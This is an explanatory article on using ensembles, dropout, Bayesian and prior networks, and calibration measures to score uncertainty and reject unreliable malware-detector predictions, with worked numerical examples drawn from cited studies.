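# Predictive uncertainty as a signal for rejecting a malware detector's predictions

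## What does it mean for a malware detector to reject a prediction?

A malware detector is a program that classifies files, such as Windows executables or Android apps, as benign or malicious. Rejecting a prediction means withholding the detector's label for a file and sending the file to an analyst or to a test that takes more time or computation. Machine-learning papers also call this selective classification, abstention or classification with a reject option, and the idea dates from C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. To choose which predictions to reject, a defender needs a score of how uncertain each one is, and the usefulness of rejection depends on the quality of that score.

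Detectors lose accuracy as software and malware change, and there is far more malware than people can inspect. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) cites a Kaspersky count of 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025. Correct labels for new files arrive late, if at all, so the detector's own score is often the only sign that a prediction may be wrong.

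### Detectors and static features

A detector uses the features $x$ of a file to compute a probability $p(x)$ that the file is malicious. It labels the file malicious if $p(x) \geq 0.5$ and benign otherwise. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) use this cut-off in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* for 24 Android detectors, which they built by combining four neural networks with six ways of producing probabilities. Files with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, though a defender might well want to treat them differently.

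Most of the detectors in this literature use static features, which software can extract from a file without running it. An Android app is a zip archive containing a file of compiled code and a manifest, which declares, among other things, the permissions the app requires. The Drebin feature set, named after a 2014 Android detector, represents both as a long row of zeros and ones. Each position stands for one feature, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a call to a given system function, and holds a 1 if the app has that feature and a 0 if it doesn't. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) found more than two million such features in 259,230 apps.

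*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) prints the record of a single Windows program file. The file is 33,334 bytes long and has no digital signature. It imports 41 functions from system libraries, including GetTickCount, which returns the time since the computer started. The record also lists each section's name, size and byte entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look), and gives the number of times each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. It reports 170 readable strings, none of them a web address. A hashing step then converts the record into a fixed-length row of numbers.

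The labels for training and testing come mostly from antivirus products. Anderson and Roth called a file malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and benign if none did, while Li and colleagues required only four products to call an app malicious. A "wrong" prediction in these experiments is therefore one that disagrees with an antivirus consensus. Both Li and colleagues and Kan and colleagues discarded apps that one to three products flagged, which made up about 9% of Kan and colleagues' source collection. A detector would probably be uncertain about those apps, so the tests leave out some of the cases that rejection is meant to handle.

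### Dataset shift

A detector learns from one collection of files and then works on another. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions of features and labels in training and in use:

$$P_{train}(x, y) \neq P_{use}(x, y)$$

Li and colleagues test detectors on three kinds of files that differ from the training data. The first kind comes from another source. They trained detectors on the Drebin collection and tested them on apps from VirusShare, a separate repository. The second kind comes from a later period, with apps from 2014 for training and apps from 2015 and 2016 for testing. A file that differs from the training data only because software or malware has changed is called a drifted file. The third kind is an evasion attempt, a malicious file that an attacker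 has altered so that a detector labels it benign while it keeps its function.

The joint distribution is the product of $P(x)$, which describes how common each kind of file is, and $P(y \mid x)$, which gives the chance that a file with features $x$ is malicious. A change in $P(x)$ alone is called covariate shift. It occurs when Google adds system functions to Android and developers adopt them, which changes the features of apps but not the chance that an app with given features is malicious. A change in $P(y \mid x)$ is called concept shift, and it means that the same features now lead to a different label. It occurs when antivirus vendors revise their verdict on a type of advertising software, even though the files stay the same.

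Real collections mix these changes. About 12% of the apps in the Drebin collection are malicious, compared with 97% of those from VirusShare, so the test on another source changes the class proportions as well as the apps' features. Evasion is hard to classify because the attacker does not change what counts as malware, but if the altered file has features that only benign apps used to have, the correct label at that point in feature space has changed. A score that depends on $x$ alone may not detect this change.

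### The rejection rule and its four outcomes

Let $u(x)$ be the uncertainty of a prediction and $t$ a threshold. The defender accepts the label if $u(x) \leq t$ and rejects it otherwise. For a single network, $u(x)$ can simply be the closeness of $p(x)$ to 0.5 or the entropy of $p(x)$.

The defender must choose $t$ using earlier data, because the new files have no labels yet. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two versions of the task. The first is to accept as many predictions as possible while keeping their error rate under a cap, and the second is to minimise the error rate while accepting at least a given share of predictions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for the first version. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with probability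 99.9% while accepting almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as correct if the true class was among the top five guesses. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the old ones, a condition that dataset shift breaks.

Herzog and colleagues set the threshold by workload instead. At the start of each month, they choose the $t$ that would have produced an average of 400 rejections a month over the previous six months. This requires only past scores, not labels.

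Suppose now that 1,000 apps arrive and 100 of them are malicious, the 10% share that Kan and colleagues adopt as a rough average of published estimates for Android. The detector finds 60 of the malicious apps, misses 40 and raises 20 false alarms, so 60 of its 1,000 labels are wrong. The defender rejects the 100 most uncertain predictions, with this (invented) result:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
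|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 870 | 70 | 940 |
| Label wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 870 correct labels that the defender accepts need no further work. The 70 correct labels that the defender rejects waste an analyst's time. Rejecting the 30 wrong labels is useful because an analyst can now correct them. The other 30 wrong labels, which the defender accepts, are silent failures, in which malware runs or a user loses a harmless app without anyone checking. Coverage, the share of files whose predictions the defender accepts, is 900/1,000, or 90%. The error rate among accepted files, called selective risk, is 30/900, or 3.3%, down from 6%. If the defender had rejected 100 files at random, about six of them would have been errors, and the error rate would have stayed at about 6%.

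Rejection can lower a detector's error rate on the accepted files while also lowering its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware that the detector finds. Suppose that 35 of the 70 correct rejected labels were malware that the detector had found, and that the 30 wrong ones were 20 missed malicious apps and 10 false alarms. The accepted files now include 25 true detections, 20 misses and 10 false alarms. The error rate has nearly halved, but F1 has fallen from 0.67 to 0.63. In 30 months of Android apps, Herzog and colleagues found that rejection lowered F1 on the accepted files for nine of sixteen combinations of detector and rejection score. Many scores therefore withheld correct detections faster than they removed errors. This result leaves out what analysts recover from the rejected files, so it does not show that the whole procedure did harm.

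### Two sources of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the training data contained few files like the one being classified. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, epistemic. A prediction can also be uncertain because the features do not determine the label, and this uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, is called aleatoric. Li and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as low where training files are dense and high where they are sparse. It should be high for an app built on system functions that appeared after the training period, and training on more such apps would reduce it. Collecting more files of the same kind does not remove aleatoric uncertainty. If two apps have identical features and only one is malicious, no detector that uses those features can separate them.

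The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the choice of features. Drebin features come from the manifest and the main code file and omit any native libraries. If the malicious twin hides its payload in such a library, the case looks like irreducible noise with Drebin features, but a richer extraction would resolve it. Li and colleagues concede in their conference slides that poor feature extraction can make the two kinds indistinguishable. Either kind is a reason to call an analyst, so the distinction matters less for the rejection rule than for detecting shift, where unfamiliar files should raise the epistemic part in particular.

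### Ranking errors above correct predictions

The rejection rule uses only the order of the scores. If a defender doubles every score and the threshold, the same files go to the analyst. A useful score must therefore rank wrong predictions above correct ones, and a rise in average uncertainty doesn't show that it does. Suppose that in the following month every score rises by the same amount, and the old threshold now rejects 500 of 1,000 files. If the order of the scores is unrelated to the errors, the analysts have five times as much work, but the 500 accepted files still have an error rate of 6%.

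The ranking is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for detecting errors, or failure AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The accept-or-reject decisions in the table above score 0.71 if ties count as half. This is close to the 0.72 that Herzog and colleagues measured for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin features, in its first six months of testing. DeepDrebin's score had fallen to 0.65 over the last six months.

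Their results also include a case where uncertainty rose but barely ranked wrong predictions above correct ones. CADE, a detector from 2021, learns a compressed representation of apps to spot drift. When Herzog and colleagues scored its predictions by the larger of the two class probabilities, the rule rejected 23.6% of apps on average, twice the intended 11.7%. The failure AUROC was 0.54 in the early months and 0.59 in the late ones. Most of the rejections came from months in which nearly every app exceeded the threshold. In 31 of 150 monthly runs (30 months, five repetitions), the rule accepted fewer than 20 apps. The score may have been responding to drift, as its average suggested, but it hardly helped to find the errors.

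A risk-coverage curve shows the ranking in more detail. To draw it, one sorts the files from least to most uncertain, accepts them one at a time, and after each file plots the error rate among the accepted files against the coverage. In the example, the error rate is 3.3% at 90% coverage and 6% at full coverage. A perfect ranking would keep it at zero up to 94% coverage, while a random one would keep it near 6% throughout. The curve can also show problems that the AUROC does not. *DRMD* (2025) presents a detector trained by reinforcement learning that can either assign one of the two labels or reject. In the comparison by Herzog and colleagues, it had the highest early failure AUROC, 0.74. Yet 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, which is higher than its overall error rate, and no practical threshold would have rejected those errors.

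The area under the curve condenses it into one number, lower being better, and how much that number should punish confident errors is a matter of dispute. An error at the very front of the order raises the curve at every later point. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this weight as excessive. They count accepted errors as a share of all files instead of accepted files, which ties the area to accuracy $a$ and failure AUROC $A$ by a simple formula:

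$$(1 - A)\,a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

With $a = 0.94$ and $A = 0.71$, this gives about 0.018, against 0.030 for random scores and 0.002 for a perfect ranking. Herzog and colleagues deliberately keep the heavier weight on confident errors because those errors escape review. In their data, the two measures rank the methods similarly (a rank correlation of 0.91). However, Traub and colleagues found that the most confident errors in their image data were often pictures with ambiguous or wrong labels. This concern also applies to malware, since antivirus labels can be wrong too.

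Either area also depends on how accurate the detector is before it rejects any predictions. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve can be lower even when its uncertainty score is no better at identifying those errors.

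## How do ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks produce an uncertainty score?

A neural network turns a file's features into a probability using weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the labels. Training ends with one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training files about as well. The predictions from these different sets tend to be similar for files that resemble the training data and can differ widely for files that don't, so the differences between them can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and variational Bayesian networks all collect several probabilities for each file, but they obtain the alternative weights in different ways.

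*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates how a single network can be overconfident. At a point far outside the training data, the network's learned function takes a large value, which the last step converts into a probability of 1. Other functions that fit the training data equally well take widely different values at that point, so the average of their probabilities is less extreme.

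### The average over weights

Bayesian statistics treats the weights $\theta$ as unknown and gives them a probability distribution. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before training. The posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ describes which are plausible given the training data $D$. The probability that a file with features $x$ is malicious is then an average over all possible weights:

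$$p(y=1 \mid x, D) = \int p(y=1 \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

A Bayesian neural network averages the probabilities from every possible network, and networks that explain the training data better count for more. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an ensemble of uncountably many networks.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of practical size. It is an integral with one dimension for every weight, and the network's formula is too complicated to integrate by hand. A detector with 10,000 input features and 200 units in its first layer has two million weights in that layer alone. Statisticians often approximate such integrals with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which uses a long random walk to draw samples from the posterior. But Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved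 Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, point out that the common versions need calculations over the whole dataset, and that malware datasets take up terabytes.

The practical alternative is to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, draw $T$ sets of weights from it, and average the resulting probabilities:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y=1 \mid x, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_t \sim q(\theta)$$

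This formula approximates the posterior with $q$, and the average over $q$ with a finite number of samples. Drawing more samples improves only the second approximation. If $q$ is much narrower than the posterior, the sampled networks will agree too closely, however many are drawn. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) also warn that a prior chosen for convenience can lead to unreasonable uncertainties, and that even the exact average over the posterior may not be robust to dataset shift.

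### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several ordinary networks instead of estimating a posterior, and they recommend using five. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the whole training set in its own random order. To classify a file, the defender runs it through all five networks and averages their probabilities with equal weights. In their version for Android apps, Li and colleagues also tried unequal weights that add up to one.

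The training loss has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a network gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If 30% of the apps with certain features are malicious, the best output for those apps is 0.3. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, already has this property, so most detectors need no change. An optional step adds a copy of each training example, shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, so that probabilities change smoothly around the example. The recommended shift is 1% of each feature's range, which makes sense for pixel brightness but not for binary features, such as whether an app requests a permission.

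Older ensemble methods make their members differ by training each one on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse. Different starting weights and shuffled data made the members differ enough. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) explains that this works because the loss has many local minima. Networks with different random seeds can end in different minima, where they have similar error rates but make different errors.

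The ensemble's members still learn from the same files and the same labels. If antivirus products wrongly label a family of advertising apps as benign, all five networks learn that mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that the label is correct.

Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble approximates Bayesian averaging or is an alternative to it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present it as an alternative. They say Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the chosen family is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is true. Nguyen and colleagues cite the opposing view, that an ensemble is an effective way to do Bayesian averaging. The score is calculated the same way under both views.

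### MC dropout

Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting. For each training example, it sets the outputs of a random selection of the network's units to zero, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same file through the network $T$ times, with a new random selection each time, and average the results.

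In matrix form, the weights of a layer on one run are

$$W = M \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z)$$

where $M$ holds the learned weights and $z$ is a random row of ones and zeros. A zero removes the corresponding unit. The members of this ensemble therefore share a single set of learned weights and differ only in which units are missing. With 200 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, about 20 units are off on each run.

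Gal and Ghahramani show that this procedure has a Bayesian interpretation. If dropout comes before every layer of weights, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the randomly masked weights and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability model over functions. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

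Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this Bayesian interpretation of dropout when the engineer chooses the dropout rate without reference to the training data. A sensible approximation of the posterior has to depend on the data, but a fixed rate of 0.1 switches off the same share of units whether the detector trained on a thousand apps or a million. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

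MC dropout is attractive mainly because a detector already trained with dropout needs no retraining. Nguyen and colleagues used it to build a Bayesian version of MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program, with a dropout rate of 0.1 and 16 runs per file. They placed dropout only before the fully connected layers near the output, so the convolutional layers, which pick out patterns in the bytes, were the same on every run. The 16 predictions therefore could not reflect uncertainty about which patterns to look for. Li and colleagues placed dropout before every layer, as the theory requires.

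Because the masks are random, the score is random too. A file close to the rejection threshold might pass on one scan and go to an analyst on the next. A defender can prevent this by using the same set of masks for every file.

### Variational Bayesian networks

Blundell and colleagues give each weight its own probability distribution and learn its shape. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, stores two numbers for each weight, a mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$ that sets the standard deviation through $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$. This formula keeps $\sigma$ positive. Each training step then works as follows:

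1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution for every weight.
2. Set each weight to $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run a batch of training files through the network with these weights and compute the loss.
4. Adjust $\mu$ and $\rho$ for every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

For example, a weight with $\mu = 0.8$ and $\rho = -3$ has a standard deviation of about 0.049. If the draw is $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the network uses a weight of about 0.873 on that step. At prediction time, the defender draws $T$ sets of weights, runs the file through the network with each set, and averages the probabilities.

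The loss has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big]$$

The first part penalises distributions that stray from the prior, and the second rewards weights that explain the training labels. The second part makes a weight's distribution narrow if the predictions depend on the weight's exact value, and the first keeps it wide if the value hardly matters.

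A feature such as a rare permission may be 0 in every training app. The network multiplies the weights for that feature by zero, so they don't affect its predictions for those apps. In a variational network, the distributions of these weights stay close to the prior. When a new app requests the permission, each draw of the weights gives it a different importance, and the predictions can diverge. The members of a deep ensemble can also diverge, because each keeps its own random starting weights for the feature. But many networks train with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and Gal and Ghahramani's derivation includes it. Weight decay would shrink the weights for this feature in every member, so the new permission would have little effect on the prediction or the disagreement.

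Blundell and colleagues' distribution also treats the weights as independent of one another, so it cannot represent two weights that work well only in combination. Wen and colleagues cite a hypothesis that variational methods explore only the area around one solution, while ensembles reach several separate ones. This could explain why ensembles usually did better on unfamiliar data in tests outside malware detection.

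### From five probabilities to a score

The score for a file comes from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ that the members or draws assign to it. Entropy measures the uncertainty of one probability. In bits, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. With $\bar p$ as the average probability, three scores follow:

$$\text{predictive entropy} = H(\bar p)$$

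$$\text{expected entropy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. Expected entropy measures the members' average uncertainty, which researchers usually attribute to noise in the data. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and it measures how much the members disagree. The table applies these formulas to three invented files and an ensemble of five members.

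| File | Members' probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A probability of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.081 bits, and a probability of 0.5 has 1 bit. The expected entropy for file B is therefore $(4 \times 0.081 + 1)/5$, or about 0.26 bits. Its average probability is 0.5, so its predictive entropy is 1 bit and its mutual information is about 0.74 bits.

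Files A and B have the same average and the same predictive entropy. All five members give uncertain predictions for file A, perhaps because benign and malicious apps in the training data share its features. Four of the members give nearly certain predictions for file B, but those predictions conflict, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine its label. A defender who rejects on predictive entropy would send both files to an analyst. One who rejects on mutual information would send only file B and accept a label for file A that is no better than a random guess.

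All the members classify file C as benign, and all three scores are low. The scores would be just as low if the file were malicious, because none of the formulas uses the true label, so rejection can't catch an error on which all the members agree.

The choice of score can also change which of two files ranks as more uncertain. Suppose all five members give one file a probability of 0.4, while four members give another file 0.01 and the fifth gives it 0.99. Predictive entropy is higher for the first file, at 0.97 bits against 0.73. Mutual information is higher for the second, at 0.65 bits against 0. Ranking by mutual information therefore puts the second file nearer the front of the analyst's queue, which helps if the fifth member has recognised a new kind of malware that the others missed.

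With two classes, predictive entropy depends only on how close the average probability is to 0.5, so ranking files by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by that closeness. An ensemble can improve this ranking by producing a better average, but only expected entropy and mutual information use the spread of the members' predictions. A single network has no spread, so its mutual information is always zero.

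Expected entropy is also an imperfect measure of noise. Five networks may all give an unfamiliar file a probability near 0.5 because none of them detects useful evidence in it. More training data could then resolve the uncertainty, even though the formula counts it as noise.

The formulas also work for models other than neural networks. Nguyen and colleagues applied them to ensembles of gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify a file through a long series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds.

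### Prior networks

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) trains a single network to predict the spread that an ensemble would show. For each file, this prior network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible probability of malware is, whereas an ordinary detector outputs only one probability. With two classes, the distribution has two positive parameters, $\alpha_{mal}$ and $\alpha_{ben}$. Their sum $\alpha_0$ is the precision, and a higher precision makes the distribution narrower. The average probability of malware is $\alpha_{mal}/\alpha_0$.

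The network needs only one pass per file because the entropies follow directly from the parameters. Predictive entropy is again $H(\alpha_{mal}/\alpha_0)$, and expected entropy in bits is

$$-\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{c}\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big[\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big]$$

where the sum runs over the two classes and $\psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function that software libraries include. Three invented outputs show the intended behaviour:

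| File | $\alpha_{mal}$, $\alpha_{ben}$ | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly malicious | 100, 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 50, 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

For the unfamiliar file, the distribution is flat, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Its mutual information is 0.28 bits, compared with 0.74 bits for file B in the ensemble. A threshold that suits an ensemble may therefore be useless for a prior network.

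Ordinary training can't teach a network to distinguish the ambiguous file from the unfamiliar one. The usual loss depends only on the average probability, which is 0.5 for both, so it leaves the precision undetermined. Malinin and Gales add a second training task, so that the network learns to output a narrow distribution centred on the correct class for examples from the training distribution and a flat one for unfamiliar examples. The loss measures the distance to each target by the KL divergence. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) later swapped the two distributions in that formula.

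The designer must therefore supply unfamiliar examples before the detector is deployed. For photographs, these can come from another image collection. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, explain that this is hard for malware because the examples should represent future threats, which keep changing. As a substitute, they altered the features of known files with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an example. They set the target parameters to 100 for ordinary training files and to 1 for the altered ones.

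These altered examples lie close to the boundary between the two classes. A new malware family could lie far from that boundary, in a region where the prior network never learned to output a flat distribution. Yumlembam and colleagues found their ensemble more reliable than the prior network under dataset shift, and they suspect the main reason is that the prior network needs unfamiliar data for training. But the two models also differed in size, as each of the ensemble's ten networks had eleven hidden layers and the prior network had three.

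A survey, *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), lists several later variants that train without unfamiliar data, including one that distils an ensemble into a single network. This network needs only one pass per file, but it requires training the ensemble first.

### Computing costs

A detector is trained occasionally but makes predictions all the time, so any extra computation per prediction is repeated far more often than extra computation in training. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that most antivirus vendors receive at least two million new malicious files a month. At 16 passes per file, where a pass is one calculation from features to probability, these files alone would require at least 32 million passes a month.

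| Method | Training | Stored parameters | Prediction per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One run | 1× | One pass |
| Deep ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ runs | $M$× | $M$ passes |
| MC dropout with $T$ draws | One run | 1× | $T$ passes |
| Variational Bayesian network with $T$ draws | One slower run | 2× | $T$ passes |
| Prior network | One run, with unfamiliar examples | About 1× | One pass |

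The total computation for MC dropout grows with the number of passes, and a busy scanning service has to provide all of it. Gal and Ghahramani say that MC dropout takes no longer than an ordinary prediction because the passes can run at the same time, which is true of the waiting time if the hardware has spare capacity.

How demanding a variational network seems depends on what it is compared with. Blundell and colleagues consider doubling the parameters a small increase for an unlimited supply of networks, since an ensemble of five needs five times as many parameters as a single network. Gal and Ghahramani consider the extra parameters and longer training time prohibitive, because dropout gives an uncertainty score without adding parameters.

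The main way to limit the computing resources an ensemble needs is to keep it small. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the uncertainty estimates improved less and less as ensembles grew beyond five members. On that basis, they used the five pre-trained networks that come with a public collection of 20 million Windows files. Li and colleagues saved memory by loading the members one at a time, but this doesn't reduce the number of passes.

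BatchEnsemble, the method of Wen and colleagues, reduces the cost by letting the members share most of their weights. Each layer has one common weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ adds two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$. Its own weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

where $\circ$ means that the computer multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In effect, $r_i$ rescales the layer's inputs and $s_i$ rescales its outputs. In the first layer of a malware detector, one member could give more importance to permissions and another to system functions, while both use the same underlying weights.

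For the layer with 10,000 inputs and 200 units, each member adds 10,200 numbers to the two million shared weights. Four members add about 2%, whereas an ordinary ensemble of four would add six million weights. The computer doesn't have to build a separate matrix for each member. It multiplies the inputs by $r_i$, applies $W$, and multiplies the result by $s_i$, so it can process all the members in one batch.

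In Wen and colleagues' tests, a BatchEnsemble of four made predictions three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble of four and used a third of the memory. For ResNet-32, an image classifier, it added 10% to the parameters of a single network. Its accuracy and uncertainty estimates were competitive with those of ordinary ensembles. These tests used images and machine translation, so it is unclear whether members that share so many parameters would disagree enough about unfamiliar malware. Training splits each batch of examples among the members, so each member learns from fewer examples per step unless the batches are larger.

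### LUNA and later detectors

Bayesian uncertainty came to malware detection with *LUNA* (Backes and Nauman, 2017), an approach to Android malware analysis that uses a much simpler model than a deep network. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a Bayesian logistic regression on the Drebin collection, with new classes for uncertain decisions. In 2021 they called it the exception in a field that otherwise neglected uncertainty.

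Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, adds up the weights of the features that an app has, and converts the sum $s$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A Bayesian version gives each weight a distribution, so the sum has a distribution too. Suppose two apps both have an average sum of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The first app has common features with well-established weights, and its sum has a standard deviation of 0.2. One standard deviation either way gives probabilities from 0.86 to 0.90. The second app has rare features, and its sum has a standard deviation of 3, so one standard deviation either way gives probabilities from 0.27 to 0.99. That range includes 0.5, so the model can't reliably classify the app.

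A detector can express this doubt in its output by labelling an app "uncertain" instead of benign or malicious. If the defender sends every such app to an analyst, this has much the same practical effect as rejection. In a linear model, an analyst could also trace the doubt to particular features, because each has its own weight and its own spread. This is harder in a deep network, which mixes the features in its hidden layers.

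Nguyen and colleagues included a Bayesian logistic regression in their experiments on Windows programs, but they drew its weights by MC dropout. Its features recorded whether a program contained each of 94,225 eight-byte sequences, selected from the million most common. Li and colleagues' 24 Android detectors, also from 2021, include MC dropout, variational, ensemble and weighted-ensemble versions, as well as unmodified networks and temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's probabilities after training.

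## How much can calibration do for a single model?

An ensemble costs several times as much to run as one network, so a defender might prefer to train a single network and correct its probabilities afterwards. The aim of the correction is calibration, which means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the definition that Li and colleagues use, a detector is well calibrated if a share $q$ of the files to which it gives a probability of $q$ are malicious:

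$$\Pr(y=1 \mid p(x)=q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \in [0,1]$$

By Li and colleagues' definition, 80 out of 100 apps given a 0.8 probability of malware should be malicious. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly different definition, in which the confidence in the predicted label should match the chance that the label is right. Suppose a detector gives half of all apps a 0.1 probability of malware and the other half 0.9, and that 20% of the first group and all of the second are malicious. Every label has a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of the labels are right, so the detector passes Guo and colleagues' test. It fails Li and colleagues' test because the two probabilities should be 0.2 and 1.

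Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was more accurate than an older five-layer one but much more overconfident. They suggest this is because a network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce its training loss further by making its predictions more extreme, and larger networks have more capacity to do this.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually report three measures, and lower is better for each. For $N$ files with labels $y_i$ (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) and probabilities $p_i$, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are

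$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-p_i)^2$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the files into $S$ bins by probability. If bin $s$ holds $n_s$ files with an average probability $c_s$, and a share $m_s$ of them is malicious, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{n_s}{N}\,|m_s - c_s|$$

NLL penalizes confident errors most heavily. A malicious file given a 0.01 probability of being malicious adds 4.6 to the sum, and one given a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2, while neither can add more than 1 to the Brier sum. ECE is easy to interpret, but Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a useless model can get a perfect score. If 10% of apps are malicious, a detector that gives every app a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero and finds no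 malware.

A large benign majority can also hide poor probabilities for malware. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 apps only three different probabilities:

| Probability | Benign apps | Malicious apps | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 880 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 60 | 100% |

The detector misses 40 of the 100 malicious apps, and for the apps at 0.30 it states half the true risk. Yet its accuracy is 96% and its ECE is only 0.017, because those apps make up just 5% of the total. Calculating NLL and the Brier score separately for each class exposes the problem:

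| Measure | Benign apps | Malicious apps | All apps | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.018 | 0.828 | 0.099 | 0.423 |
| Brier score | 0.002 | 0.245 | 0.026 | 0.124 |

Li and colleagues propose the averages in the last column as metrics, called balanced NLL and balanced Brier score. For ECE, they replace the weight $n_s/N$ with $1/S$, so that every bin counts equally. This unweighted ECE is 0.104 in the example, six times the ordinary value. The same problem can arise with other security data. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) cites an evaluation of AI-agent security in which the average calibration error was low despite confident errors on groups of attacks.

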